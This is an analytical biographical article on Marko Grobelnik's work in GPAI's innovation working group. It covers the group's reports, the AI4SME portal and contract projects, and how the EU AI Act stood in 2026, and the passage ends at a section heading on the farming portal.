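# Marko Grobelnik's work as an expert in the Global Partnership on AI

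## What GPAI was and where Grobelnik sat in it

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and outside specialists work together on the responsible use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in June 2020, on the basis of a Canadian and French initiative within the G7. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, belonged to it from the first year as an expert from Slovenia. He sat in the working group on innovation and commercialisation, called the innovation group from here on. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI work of the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and took on a new set of governing bodies, which the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* sets out. (In EU law the letters GPAI stand for general-purpose AI, which is a different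 thing.)

GPAI was meant to do applied work that would help put the OECD's 2019 AI principles into practice. The Slovenian government's launch notice, GOV.SI's *Slovenia among the countries establishing the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), mentions research, pilot projects and experiments, with the response to COVID-19 as the first concern. GPAI's revised *Terms of Reference* (2022), which the member governments approved in Tokyo, set clearer limits. GPAI would leave high-level norms and policy to others and would stay out of national defence. Membership created no legally binding rights or obligations.

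### How the partnership worked

The organisation chart in GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020) shows that the basic structure was in place by the first autumn. A council of member governments was at the top, above a steering committee and a plenary of all the experts. The experts worked in four groups: responsible AI (with a subgroup on the pandemic), data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

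The council had final authority. Under the 2022 rules it met once a year at the level of ministers or their deputies, and three times a year at working level as an "executive council". The ministers admitted new members and approved the themes for the coming year. The executive council approved the budget and the projects, and appointed the experts. The council voted only if a member objected, and most decisions then needed a two-thirds majority.

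GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) lists five government representatives and six experts on the steering committee; the 2022 revision lists six of each. The experts' seats went to the chair of the plenary and to one person each from science, industry, civil society, the trade unions and international organisations. The plenary had between 100 and 150 members in 2021 and met at least once a year, at the annual summit.

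GPAI's secretariat, at the OECD in Paris, served the council and the steering committee and had no role in the substance of the experts' work. Two support centres served the experts. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* identifies them as CEIMIA in Montreal, which supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and a centre in Paris at Inria, the French national institute for digital research, which supported the other two. Grobelnik's group therefore dealt with the Paris centre. Although the OECD housed the secretariat, GPAI was legally and editorially separate from it before the merger. The OECD was a permanent observer, and one of its policy analysts, Alistair Nolan, sat in on the innovation group.

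### From nomination to published report

Experts could join GPAI through nomination by a member government or, from 2021, by applying directly. GPAI took in 15 direct applicants that year. Grobelnik was in the innovation group by 2020, so he was most likely nominated, probably by Slovenia, which announced in its launch notice that nine Slovenian experts would join the working groups. This is an inference, since no nomination document has come to light.

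Experts served three-year terms. The 2022 rules allowed each GPAI member to nominate up to three people. The executive council appointed experts on the steering committee's recommendation, and the committee then assigned them to groups, taking into account diversity and the experts' stated interests. GPAI did not pay its experts, and they had to find their own funding for travel. It expected six to eight hours of work a month from each of them, which probably limited what any one expert could contribute.

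The route to a project was fairly long. According to the GPAI rules of 2022, it ran like this:

1. The country due to take the chair next proposed themes for the year, drawing on suggestions from the experts, and the ministers approved them.
2. Each working group proposed projects to the steering committee.
3. The steering committee turned the proposals into a work plan, which the executive council approved.
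4. The working group picked at least three of its experts to lead each project.
5. The group sent drafts or progress reports to the steering committee and the executive council for comment. All the project leads had to approve the final text, which had to name the experts who had approved it.

Practice in the innovation group had been looser. According to GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2021), the experts chose two projects collectively after guidance from the steering committee. A third project followed in 2022. Each project had two leaders that year, while the later minimum was three. One of the leaders, Yann Dietrich of the technology company Atos, was formally an observer in the group, not an expert.

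A finished report gave the views of the experts. The council could welcome it, discuss it and issue its own recommendations based on it, but no government had to do anything. The notice at the front of GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Groupe Report* (2020) attributes the contents to the "personal opinions of GPAI experts" and separates them from the views of the experts' employers, GPAI, the OECD and the members of either. (The notice also names the wrong working group as the author, presumably because someone copied it from another group's report.) The 2021 notice keeps the same formula, but by 2022 the notice had dropped the word "personal" and attributed the opinions to the experts "involved".

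The 2020 report has a second disclaimer, which matters more to anyone interested in one member's views. The report states that its authors had aimed at consensus but "not everyone necessarily agreed with every statement or recommendation". Grobelnik's listing as a contributor is therefore good evidence that he belonged to the group, but not that he held any particular opinion in the text.

### Grobelnik's background

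Grobelnik works on machine learning, text and data mining, and network analysis. He co-leads the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Jožef Stefan Institute, the core technical partner of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which tracks AI research, investment, jobs and legislation worldwide. He also co-founded the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), which opened in Ljubljana in 2020 under the auspices of UNESCO. He runs Quintelligence, a company that builds AI systems for businesses, and the public broadcaster RTV Slovenija credits him with founding a second firm, Cycorp Europe. Slovenia made him its "Digital Champion" in 2016. In Kongres Magazine's *Interview with Marko Grobelnik* (2020), he described the role as speaking up for the profession where an unbiased opinion is useful. GPAI was one of several advisory roles, which also included membership of ONE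 AI, the OECD's network of AI experts, and CAHAI, the Council of Europe committee that did the early work on an AI treaty.

### The membership record

The 2020 report, which the group prepared for GPAI's first summit in Montreal, lists Grobelnik as an ordinary member. It describes him as deputy head of the AI department at the Jožef Stefan Institute and a member of IRCAI's core management group. The GPAI group then had 30 experts from 15 countries. Françoise Soulié-Fogelman of Hub France IA and Jean-François Gagné of the Canadian company Element AI co-chaired it, and four other members led sub-groups.

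Grobelnik's entry was unchanged in the 2021 list, when the group had 35 experts, and in GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2022), when it had 42. The 2021 and 2022 reports thank the project leaders by name in their forewords, and he is not among them. A second Slovenian, Blaž Zupan of the University of Ljubljana, is listed with him each year from 2020 to 2022.

The Slovenian government's notice on the December 2023 summit in New Delhi, GOV.SI's *Slovenia at Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit in India* (2023), places Grobelnik in the innovation group with Vili Podgorelec of the University of Maribor. It gives Grobelnik's affiliation as "ICJ", probably a mistake for IJS, the Slovenian initials of his institute. A three-year term that began in 2020 would have ended during 2023, so somebody must have renewed or extended his appointment. No public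 record of that decision has surfaced.

The last list is on the group's web page, which exists in two copies, GPAI's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialization* and the OECD's archived *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation*. The list is undated in both. It has Podgorelec in place of Zupan, which is consistent with the line-up of December 2023 and rules out the list printed in 2022. By then the group was down to 27 experts, only seven of whom had been named in 2020. Grobelnik was one of the seven, so he was among its longest-serving members. There is no sign of a later list, and it is unclear whether he remained a GPAI expert after the merger of July 2024.

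### Expert and delegate

The introduction to the September 2020 Kongres Magazine interview describes Grobelnik as representing Slovenia in GPAI, as does a later conference biography, the OECD's *Marko Grobelnik*. But GPAI's 2021 guidance and 2022 rules both explicitly say that experts take part as individuals and, in GPAI's words, "do not represent any organisation or country".

A delegate spoke on a government's instructions and took part in council decisions on members, themes and money. An expert had a vote in the working group and in the election of the plenary's chair, and could sign a text that his own government disliked. The same applied to experts who worked for a government, since the rules had them sit as individuals too. In 2022 the innovation group had four such members among its 42 experts, including Robert Kroplewski, the Polish digital minister's plenipotentiary.

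The GOV.SI notice on the New Delhi summit shows the difference between the two roles. Ambassador Tadej Rupel, who coordinated Slovenia's foreign policy on digital matters, represented the country at the summit and in the ministerial council. The notice reports the positions Slovenia took there, including a call for more projects on the problems of the Global South. It names Grobelnik in a separate paragraph, among the "national experts". The phrase is loose, but the notice makes clear that he was not the delegate.

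A job at the Jožef Stefan Institute does not show which role a person had in GPAI. Martin Marzidovsek is also a researcher there, and he advises Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation. His OECD profile, *Martin Marzidovsek*, likewise lists him as representing Slovenia in GPAI. Because he has a ministry post, that description could be literally true in his case.

The country that GPAI printed after each expert's name shows where the person came from. It doesn't show that the expert represented a member country, since the same lists put Ghana after Dorothy Gordon's name and Sri Lanka after Helani Galpaya's, and neither country was a member of GPAI. In Grobelnik's case, the label probably means only that he was one of the experts from Slovenia, and most likely one whom Slovenia had nominated.

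The biographies also say that he "represents" Slovenia in ONE AI and CAHAI, whose membership terms differed from GPAI's. OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describe ONE AI as an advisory network of volunteers whose expert groups are not official OECD bodies. At least part of CAHAI, the Council of Europe's committee, was more closely linked to governments. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Policy Development Group (CAHAI-PDG)* (2020) provided for up to 20 experts "designated by member States". "Represents Slovenia" is therefore more likely to be literally true of his CAHAI seat than of his seats in GPAI or ONE AI.

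### His own statements

No statement by Grobelnik about GPAI or its projects has been found in English or Slovenian, though the Slovenian press may well contain one. Where interviews with him mention GPAI, they do so in the interviewer's introduction. His answers to Kongres Magazine in September 2020 were about Slovenia's place in AI research. He thought the country was among the best in the world for results but "less brilliant" in the number of companies building the technology. He also saw room for small players in work that depends more on ideas than on expensive computers. That is close to the innovation group's concern with small and medium-sized enterprises, but he did not make the connection.

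The introduction to the second interview, GOV.SI's *The COVID-19 pandemic has created a new reality* (February 2021), lists GPAI among the organisations with which Grobelnik had worked on the future regulation of AI. That description fits the Council of Europe and the European Commission, which are also on the list, rather better than it fits GPAI, which left rule-making to others. In the interview itself, Grobelnik talked about the pandemic, misleading news and jobs. He estimated that Slovenia had about 200 AI researchers and up to 20 companies active in the field.

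Grobelnik's public talks on international AI policy have been about the OECD. Those on his OECD page deal with a scheme for classifying AI systems and with data on AI jobs. *OECD AI Policy Framework & Some Thoughts on AI* (Grobelnik, 2025), the slides for a talk in Oslo on 15 January 2025, covers the OECD's definition of an AI system, its principles and its observatory. He then drew two lessons from policy work there: lawyers and engineers mean different things by the same terms, and technology moves faster than policymakers can regulate it. The slides do not mention GPAI, which had merged with the OECD's AI work six months earlier. The recent items on the news page of the Jožef Stefan Institute's AI laboratory, where he comments on a national AI platform, advanced chips and the future of paid work, do not mention it either.

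## The 2020 report on AI business models and government policy

GPAI's innovation group formed three sub-groups in the summer of 2020, and its first report is dated November 2020. Each sub-group produced one main chapter. Grobelnik is listed as a contributor to the chapters on new business models and the public sector, but not to the one on the private sector. Hemant Darbari, who ran India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, chaired the sub-group on new business models. Laurence Liew of AI Singapore, a national programme for AI research and adoption, chaired the one on the public sector. Four other experts, including Darbari, worked on the same two chapters as Grobelnik. Neither chapter shows who wrote what, so no passage can be traced to him.

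The group acknowledged that it had listed goals and challenges without working out solutions in much detail, and it postponed intellectual property until 2021. It also acknowledged that it had not studied the problems of small firms closely, although its mandate gave them special attention. It left the effects of the pandemic to another GPAI group, apart from predicting that COVID-19 would speed up the adoption of AI and might widen the gap between advanced and less advanced countries. Not every member agreed with every statement, so "the group" below refers to its published text.

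### Three ways to charge for AI

The business-models chapter starts from the idea that AI technology and its business models were changing at the same time, whereas in the earlier internet and mobile waves the technology changed first and business models followed. The group attributed much of this to a feedback loop in which a company collects data from its customers, uses the data to improve its product, and so wins more customers and more data. Its evidence was the soaring share prices of Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Apple, which is weak support because share prices rise for many reasons and the group picked four companies that had done well.

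The report then described three models. Under payment by outcome, which the group called "value as a service", the customer pays according to what the AI system achieves. The group's example was a system that saves energy in a factory.

Suppose a factory spends €1 million a year on energy (all figures here are invented). A supplier spends €60,000 building an AI system that runs the machinery more efficiently, and then €6,000 a year operating it. The factory pays nothing up front but gives the supplier 30% of its savings. If the system cuts the energy bill by 12%, the factory saves €120,000 a year and pays the supplier €36,000. After operating costs, the supplier has €30,000 a year left and recovers its €60,000 in two years. If the system cuts the bill by only 4%, the supplier receives €12,000 a year, has €6,000 left after operating costs, and takes ten years to recover its investment.

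The customer therefore does not pay for software that does not work, and the supplier carries the risk. This is why the group expected such businesses to need a lot of funding and a long time to pay off, unless they could build quickly on shared tools. The contract also has to separate the software's effect on the bill from other causes. If the factory's bill falls by €100,000 only because it loses orders, a careless contract would make it pay €30,000 for savings that the software did not produce. The group did not examine this problem.

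Renting AI as a service works more like an electricity supply. The customer pays by time, number of uses or quantity of data, and the cost becomes a running expense instead of an investment. The group thought this model suited computing infrastructure, data and communications. It suspected that large companies would dominate some of these markets because they require such heavy investment, and it saw room for "multi trillion-dollar businesses" in which the winner takes all. It admitted that it would be tricky to stop such a monopoly from holding back innovation elsewhere.

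Joint development suits cases where the supplier has good algorithms and the customer has data that nobody else can get. The supplier gains knowledge of the industry and a tested product to sell to others, or a lasting relationship with that customer. The group called this "co-opetition", because the partners may cooperate on one part of the business and compete on another. It stressed that such deals need carefully written terms for sharing revenue, which seems right because the supplier's next customer could easily be a competitor of the first.

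The chapter's one longer case is Lemonade, a home insurer that uses machine learning to assess risks and handle claims. The case does not illustrate any of the three models very well because, as the group described it, Lemonade uses AI to run its own insurance business and does not supply it to other firms.

The group also warned that governments may tax too much or too little when payment depends on results and the parties are in several countries, because it may be hard to work out how much was earned in each country.

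### Large technology firms and certification

The group could not agree on whether large technology companies threaten innovation. The argument that they do rests on their access to data, infrastructure and talent. A company that supplies the infrastructure can learn from the data how its customers' markets work, and then enter those markets. The private-sector chapter supports part of this argument. It reports that making a collection of speech recordings five times larger cuts the speech recognition error rate by 10% or more, a gain that used to take a generation of research.

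The group also cited the opposing view, that the large companies do not act as monopolies and that talk of "data monopolies" is exaggerated. Most of the analyses it cited for this view came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in the United States, whose president, Robert Atkinson, was a member of the group. The analyses may still be right, but they were hardly independent of the group. A better point for this side, made in the private-sector chapter, is that some industrial AI systems, such as those of Rockwell Automation, can learn from fairly small data sets.

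The group wrote that it had not settled the question and "might never" do so, but it concluded that the large companies dominate innovation as measured by scientific publications. Publications are weak evidence here, because a company that publishes a great deal may be helping its rivals by giving methods away, or it may still be shutting them out of the market. Evidence on whether small firms manage to enter and survive in markets where large ones control the data and computing would be more useful, but the group had none. It recommended that competition authorities watch the large companies and that governments look for ways to give small firms and universities cheaper access to computing.

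The business-models chapter also proposes economic incentives for certification, auditing and ethics services. The group worried that companies in countries with lax standards would gain an unfair advantage, and suggested that GPAI could help by encouraging responsible use and "in some areas, requiring AI certification and auditing". The proposal is a few lines long and doesn't specify which areas, who would do the certifying or against what standard. *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work*, by the co-chairs, Soulié-Fogelman and Gagné, had listed a review of auditability and certification, and experiments on certification, among the possible topics for the following period.

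The proposal also appears to conflict with the public-sector chapter, in which the group warned against government "pre-approval of algorithms". The two are compatible if private auditors do the checking, or if it happens after a product reaches the market, but the group did not explain this. Grobelnik is named as a contributor to both chapters, which is one more reason not to read either as his own opinion.

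### Advice to governments

The public-sector sub-group set out seven principles for AI policy:

1. Give priority to AI innovation and commercialisation, and measure how far industries have adopted AI.
2. Treat large and small firms alike.
3. Balance the public interest against commercial goals.
4. Hold AI to the same requirements as other technologies in the same use.
5. Open support policies to companies from all countries that back GPAI's principles.
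6. Let ethical principles guide decisions where regulation gives no clear answer.
7. Promote international cooperation, since AI models benefit from varied data.

The second principle, that policies should be neutral, is hard to reconcile with the sub-group's request directly after it for extra support and dedicated policies for start-ups and small firms. Presumably the sub-group meant that rules should be the same for everyone while subsidies could differ, but it listed tax and research funding among the policies that should be neutral.

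The sub-group then gave governments five tasks, and an appendix with examples of each.

| Task | What the sub-group wanted | An example from the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and trust platforms | Computing power open to firms of all sizes, and secure ways to share data | Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, a public computing service for AI |
| Coordination of scarce resources | A national AI strategy and centres for particular industries | The NHS AI Lab, which brings together health services, academics and companies in the UK |
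| Literacy and talent | Several routes into AI work besides a degree, and basic knowledge for the public | A British fund of up to £24 million to train or retrain 2,500 people |
| Balanced regulation | Consultation with industry, regulators who understand AI, and use of technical standards | Singapore's model framework for AI governance in companies |
| Support for adoption | Help for firms to build their own skills, and for researchers to commercialise their work | AI Singapore's 100 Experiments, with up to S$250,000 per project, which the company must match |

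None of the 27 public-sector or 14 private-sector examples is Slovenian, although both Slovenian members of the group, Grobelnik and Blaž Zupan, are listed as contributors to the chapter. Singapore has six of the public-sector examples, the most of any country, and four of those are programmes of AI Singapore, the chair's organisation. The selection probably reflects who sent in material. The group called its catalogue "in no way exhaustive" and invited additions from other countries.

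The examples are also weak evidence. Most entries have a heading for the "elements of success", but the text under it mostly describes the programme's aims. Some usage figures are given, such as the hundreds of organisations that had used the Japanese computing service, but there is no comparison with firms that had no such help. The group left the full analysis for later.

Its list of things to avoid is more pointed. On regulation, the sub-group advised against:

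- one-size-fits-all mandates, including broad requirements to explain AI decisions
- rules that governments draft without consulting industry and other stakeholders
- bans on technologies where governments could regulate their uses instead
- strict privacy rules that "unduly limit" the collection and use of data, and bans on moving data across borders
- limits on who may develop software, for which it cited a bill in Quebec that was stopped at the last minute

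The rest concerns governments' own conduct. Governments should not hand all their AI development to consultants, monopolise computing infrastructure, or make companies dependent on public money. The sub-group thought it would be a double standard to urge companies to use AI while avoiding it in the public service. Policy should also narrow social gaps, for example by dealing with "data poverty", the shortage of data on some places and groups of people.

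### Sector rules or a general law

The sub-group's main advice on regulation was to use existing rules. Regulators already assess risks in health care, finance and transport, and the sub-group wanted any new requirements for AI added to those rules rather than put in a separate regime. A reasonable argument for this is that a sector regulator knows what can go wrong in its own field, while a second regime means more paperwork and perhaps contradictory demands. One can also argue from fairness that if a bank must explain why its software refused a loan, it should have to explain a loan officer's refusal too.

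The weak point is what happens where no sector regulator is in charge. The sub-group told governments to look for gaps before they legislate, and suggested that existing law on liability and consumer protection might already be enough. But it did not discuss uses that cut across industries, such as software that sorts job applications. It also gave no example of a government that had found a gap and closed it through sector rules. (The group came back to regulation and innovation in a later project.)

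The EU instead passed a general law, the AI Act of 2024, which applies directly in Slovenia. The European Commission's explanatory page, *AI Act*, argues that existing law gives some protection but is "insufficient". It is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so it is hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly in a job application or a claim for benefits. EU lawmakers made a related argument in 2026 when they amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI". In the preamble, they named bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks inherent in AI systems (the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, is a copy of the official text). They answered the complaint about duplication by saying that companies can build the AI checks into their existing risk and quality management.

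The Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk. It leaves most systems unregulated, sets strict requirements for high-risk ones and prohibits nine practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

Most of the Act's prohibitions ban a use of AI and leave the technology legal. The Act forbids emotion recognition at work and in schools, but elsewhere treats it as high-risk and permits it under conditions. That is close to governing uses. The prohibitions still partly conflict with the sub-group's advice, because the sub-group also wrote that governments should "as far as possible" avoid banning applications of AI, and social scoring is an application.

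The newest prohibition is a hard case for the sub-group's advice. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks the rule if the system is meant to produce such material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce. A general image generator with adequate safeguards therefore stays legal. Without the prohibition, no sector regulator would clearly have been responsible for "nudification" apps, and these apps seem to have no acceptable use to regulate.

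### The AI Act in late 2026

The Act is now partly in force. The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Most of the remaining provisions followed on 2 August 2026, and the ban on nudification apps on 2 December 2026. The duties for high-risk AI, the part most relevant to the sub-group's argument, have not yet started. Lawmakers postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

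The main reason was a shortage of technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

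This only partly supports the sub-group's warning about bureaucracy. Lawmakers conceded that the burden on companies had been heavier than expected, but they blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Sector rules for AI would also need standards. The sub-group had recommended standards as a way for policy to keep up with the technology, but in the EU they have so far been the slowest part of the system.

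In one industry, machinery, the EU has now largely done what the sub-group advised. The AI Act has two lists of product laws. Makers of products covered by the first list must meet the Act's high-risk duties directly, while for products covered by the second, the requirements come through the sector's own law. Civil aviation was already on the second list, and in 2026 lawmakers moved machinery there too, calling this a "sectoral approach". According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a briefing from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, machinery manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. For products still on the first list, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where sector law already protects people equally well, so that it can limit the overlapping duties.

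*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) sets out the European Trade Union Confederation's objection to the change for machinery. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show why. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the machinery rules, and Ståhl and Romani see the time until then as a gap in protection. The gap is smaller than they suggest, because the high-risk duties for other products do not begin until the same date. Their argument is stronger on the content of the safeguards, because nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry them over. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but a standard cannot create a protection that is missing from the law.

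Other critics think the EU has changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". The European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents it as a merit that the main provisions and the risk-based approach survive. Both sides agree that the general law is largely intact but disagree about whether it should be.

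Neither the sub-group nor the EU's lawmakers had data on how the two approaches affect innovation or safety. Such data may become available after August 2028, when AI in machinery is due to fall under the machinery rules and AI in toys, lifts and medical devices under the Act. The comparison will still be imperfect, because the law requires the Commission to give machinery a level of protection consistent with the Act.

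## The group's projects for small firms, contracts, farming and regulation, 2021 to 2024

After its 2020 report the innovation group turned from advising governments to making things that companies could use. It ran four projects while Grobelnik was a listed member:

- the AI4SME portal, a website template that matches small firms with suppliers of AI systems, from 2021
- guidance on intellectual property, also from 2021, which grew into a project on contracts for sharing data and AI models
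- a version of the portal for farming, from February 2022
- a project on regulating AI without holding back innovation, which came out of a private session at the Paris summit in November 2021

The group's annual reports do not name Grobelnik as a leader of any of these projects. His clearest link is to the portal. *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs* (Tan, 2022) lists him among the 24 members of that project's advisory group. The same page credits 20 of them with writing, contributing to, reviewing or commenting on the report, but not Grobelnik, Robert Atkinson, Umakant Soni or Toby Walsh. He may have given advice that the credits leave out.

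Grobelnik was not among the 12 members of the farming project's advisory group in 2022. The 2021 documents don't show whether he sat on a committee, because GPAI's working group report for that year lists all 35 experts without assigning them to committees, and the separate report on the portal has no list of members.

### One small firm on the AI4SME portal

Ingo Hoffmann of AI.Hamburg and Laurence Liew of AI Singapore led the portal project. GPAI's *SMEs Committee Report* (2021) gives three reasons why small firms are slow to start using AI: they struggle to find suppliers they can trust, they don't know enough about AI to see where it would help, and they have nobody to advise them on a strategy. The committee drew these reasons from its members' discussions and experience, not from a survey of small firms.

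GPAI supplied only the template. Each country had to translate the site, adapt it to local law and appoint an operator to run it.

A window manufacturer with 40 employees that wants software to spot flaws in glass, for example, could start with AIMIND, a self-assessment of its readiness for AI. AIMIND has 12 questions on the firm's organisation, ethics and governance, business case, data and computing infrastructure. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and the average puts the firm into one of four levels: AI Unaware, AI Aware, AI Ready or AI Competent.

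The window maker scores 1 on six questions. Its managers support AI but have set no money aside, its staff use AI tools but distrust the results, and the firm prefers tried and tested products. It has an idea for using AI but has not worked out its value, somebody looks after data quality informally, and most of the data is in separate spreadsheets. It scores 0 on the other six questions because it has no AI specialists, fewer than a quarter of its staff understand AI, and it has never considered AI governance, risk levels, common data definitions or the computing that AI needs. Its average is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5, between the scores for Unaware and Aware. The advice for both levels is to buy a ready-made system rather than build one.

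That is sensible advice for such a firm, but reaching it doesn't require 12 questions. The averaging is a bigger problem. A company that scores 3 on ten questions and 0 on both questions about governance and risk still averages 2.5, close to the top of the scale. Yet the committee called governance the most important thing the index checks.

Suppliers go through a longer process. They register, complete a second index called SPMIND, which rates their own maturity, sit an interview and upload examples of their work. The operator then decides whether to list them. GPAI made SPMIND a required step in 2022. According to the 2021 report, the platform "ensures" that every listed product complies with ethical principles such as the OECD's. A questionnaire and an interview cannot establish that, since neither tests the product.

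The window maker can now search the examples and the list of suppliers. In the 2022 version, the search matched only exact words, so a firm that typed "vehicle" would miss an example about cars. Testers asked for a search by meaning, which the group had added by 2023, together with thresholds that filter the results. Such a search typically scores how close each description is in meaning to the query and hides those below a set score. On a small site, a threshold that is too strict may leave the window maker with an empty page, while one that is too loose lets through irrelevant results, such as software for inspecting car paint.

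Under the 2021 plan, readiness was also supposed to narrow the results, as suppliers could state how mature a customer had to be before considering their product. In 2022, testers asked the group to align the two indexes, which did not yet match. Once the window maker has found a likely supplier, it contacts them through the portal, and the two work out the rest themselves.

### The field test and the national portals

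Four countries tried the portal for three months from mid-June 2022. Tan gives the figures by country:

| | France | Germany | Poland | Singapore | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers registered | 24 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 63 |
| Supplier profiles | 15 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 29 |
| Examples of AI use uploaded | 22 | 4 | 0 | 27 | 53 |
| Small firms that took AIMIND | 15 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 53 |
| Feedback forms from small firms | 9 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 23 |

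The small firms that replied were mostly content. Three-quarters found an example of AI use on the portal, and about eight in ten thought AIMIND helpful. But fewer than half of the firms that took AIMIND sent in a form, and almost all the forms came from France and Singapore, the two countries with the most to look at. In Poland 27 firms took AIMIND, more than in the other three countries together, but the Polish site had one supplier profile and no examples. Only one Polish firm sent in a form. (The percentages also don't quite fit the table: 75% of 23 is not a whole number, while 24 replies would fit all of them.)

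Suppliers complained about the work involved. Most of those surveyed needed 15 to 30 minutes just to register, and some could not tell which of the two indexes they were meant to complete. Operators had to follow up with suppliers and correct poor machine translations by hand. After getting their AIMIND score, small firms still wanted to know what to do next, although the tool was meant to guide them.

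The operators had recruited mainly through their own contacts, so the test gave little evidence of whether firms with no interest in AI, which the project most wanted to reach, would come to the site. The test was about usability, and Tan reports no purchase or joint project that came from a match.

Singapore and Poland launched portals in 2023. The Polish government's website, gov.pl, reported the Polish launch on 4 December. Poland's contact point added an entry for the portal, *AI4MSP* (2025), to the OECD's database of national AI policies in August 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it that December. According to *AI4MSP*, the Future Industry Platform Foundation runs the site, which includes the AIMIND test. The Polish portal was therefore probably still operating at the end of 2025, though the entry is not evidence that many firms used it.

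No similar evidence of activity has been found for the Singapore portal after its launch. France and Germany took part in the test, but there is no evidence that either later launched publicly. Stefaniak wrote in a conference paper analysing the template that several countries were putting it into practice, and named Poland.

Although Slovenia had two experts in the group, it did not take part in the field test, and no evidence of a Slovenian portal has been found. None of the countries published how many firms found a supplier through the portal, the figure that would show whether the idea works.

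### Contracts for data and AI models

The second project was the *IP Primer*, a guide for start-ups that train AI models, which the group's intellectual property committee wrote in 2021. These firms have to decide what to patent, what to keep secret and what to publish, and the rules differ between countries. Eight companies reviewed the guide and gave interviews, and the committee then expanded the parts on trade secrets and on reusing trained models. The reviews and interviews are some evidence that the guide reached its intended readers, but GPAI published no figures on its later use.

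Yann Dietrich of Atos and Lee Tiedrich of Duke University led the project in 2022. That year the committee added guidance on scraping, the automatic collection of data from public websites, under the law of the EU, Japan, Singapore and the United States. It also interviewed eight organisations about sharing data, including Google, Microsoft, Creative Commons and the Linux Foundation. From 2023 it worked only on contracts.

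For example, a hospital might be willing to let a company train a model on its X-ray images. The two have to settle who owns the model, whether the company may keep it when the agreement ends, whether the company may pass the images on, and who pays if the model is faulty. Without an accepted form, their lawyers have to write these terms from scratch, and a small hospital may well give up or sign whatever the company sends.

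Software developers and artists largely solved a similar problem with open-source and Creative Commons licences, which let people share work on known terms without negotiating. The committee wanted something comparable for data and models. It proposed a set of contracts to choose from, because one form could not suit every case, and accepted that some parties would still need their own terms.

In 2023 it held one workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich and another at Duke's premises in Washington. Participants included lawyers, engineers and economists, and people from the World Bank and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. In *How can standard contract terms advance responsible AI data and model sharing*, Tiedrich and Avdulla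 report strong demand for standard terms. Many participants wanted to begin with shared definitions, since parties cannot agree on who owns a "model" if they mean different things by the word.

Demand at a workshop on contracts is not very surprising. It is less clear whether data users would choose a contract if they could do without one. Tiedrich and Avdulla suggest that standard terms could be an efficient alternative to infringing intellectual property. That is plausible for a company that fears being sued, but a company that expects the courts to allow scraping has little reason to pay for a licence, however well drafted. The terms might also help weaker parties less than the committee hoped. If large companies write the standard, it will probably suit them, which is presumably one reason the workshops put so much weight on involving many kinds of people in the drafting.

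The committee also claimed that contracts could help advance AI safety. It argued that easier lawful access to suitable data could reduce bias and false output. To limit misuse, a developer that releases a model openly can forbid dangerous uses in the licence and require anyone who passes the model on to keep the same terms.

Contract terms would work best on companies with a reputation and assets to lose. They would do much less against a criminal who downloads the model anonymously, because the developer would have to notice the breach and then find the person. The committee seems to have understood this, since it paired contracts with enforcement, technical tools and codes of conduct, and recommended that people continue to consider how contracts can help. It offered no case in which a licence term had prevented harm. On this evidence, contracts may be a useful addition to other safeguards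 but would be a poor substitute for them.

For 2024 the committee planned an "AI Contract Terms Incubator", an online forum where anyone could post draft clauses and get comments. Tiedrich and Avdulla described it as still in the planning phase. The OECD's archive of the group's work lists no report from it, and there is no sign that it ever opened.

MLCommons, a technology consortium that funded later research by the Open Data Institute and Duke, still described the lack of widely accepted data licences as a significant hurdle. VIADUCT's *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (2026), which covers the European Union, found that licences can make the legal position clearer but that complicated contracts are an obstacle. It concluded that no single solution is enough. The committee had reached much the same view in 2023, and the later findings support it, but the committee did not produce a standard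 contract that anyone is known to have signed.

### The farming portal

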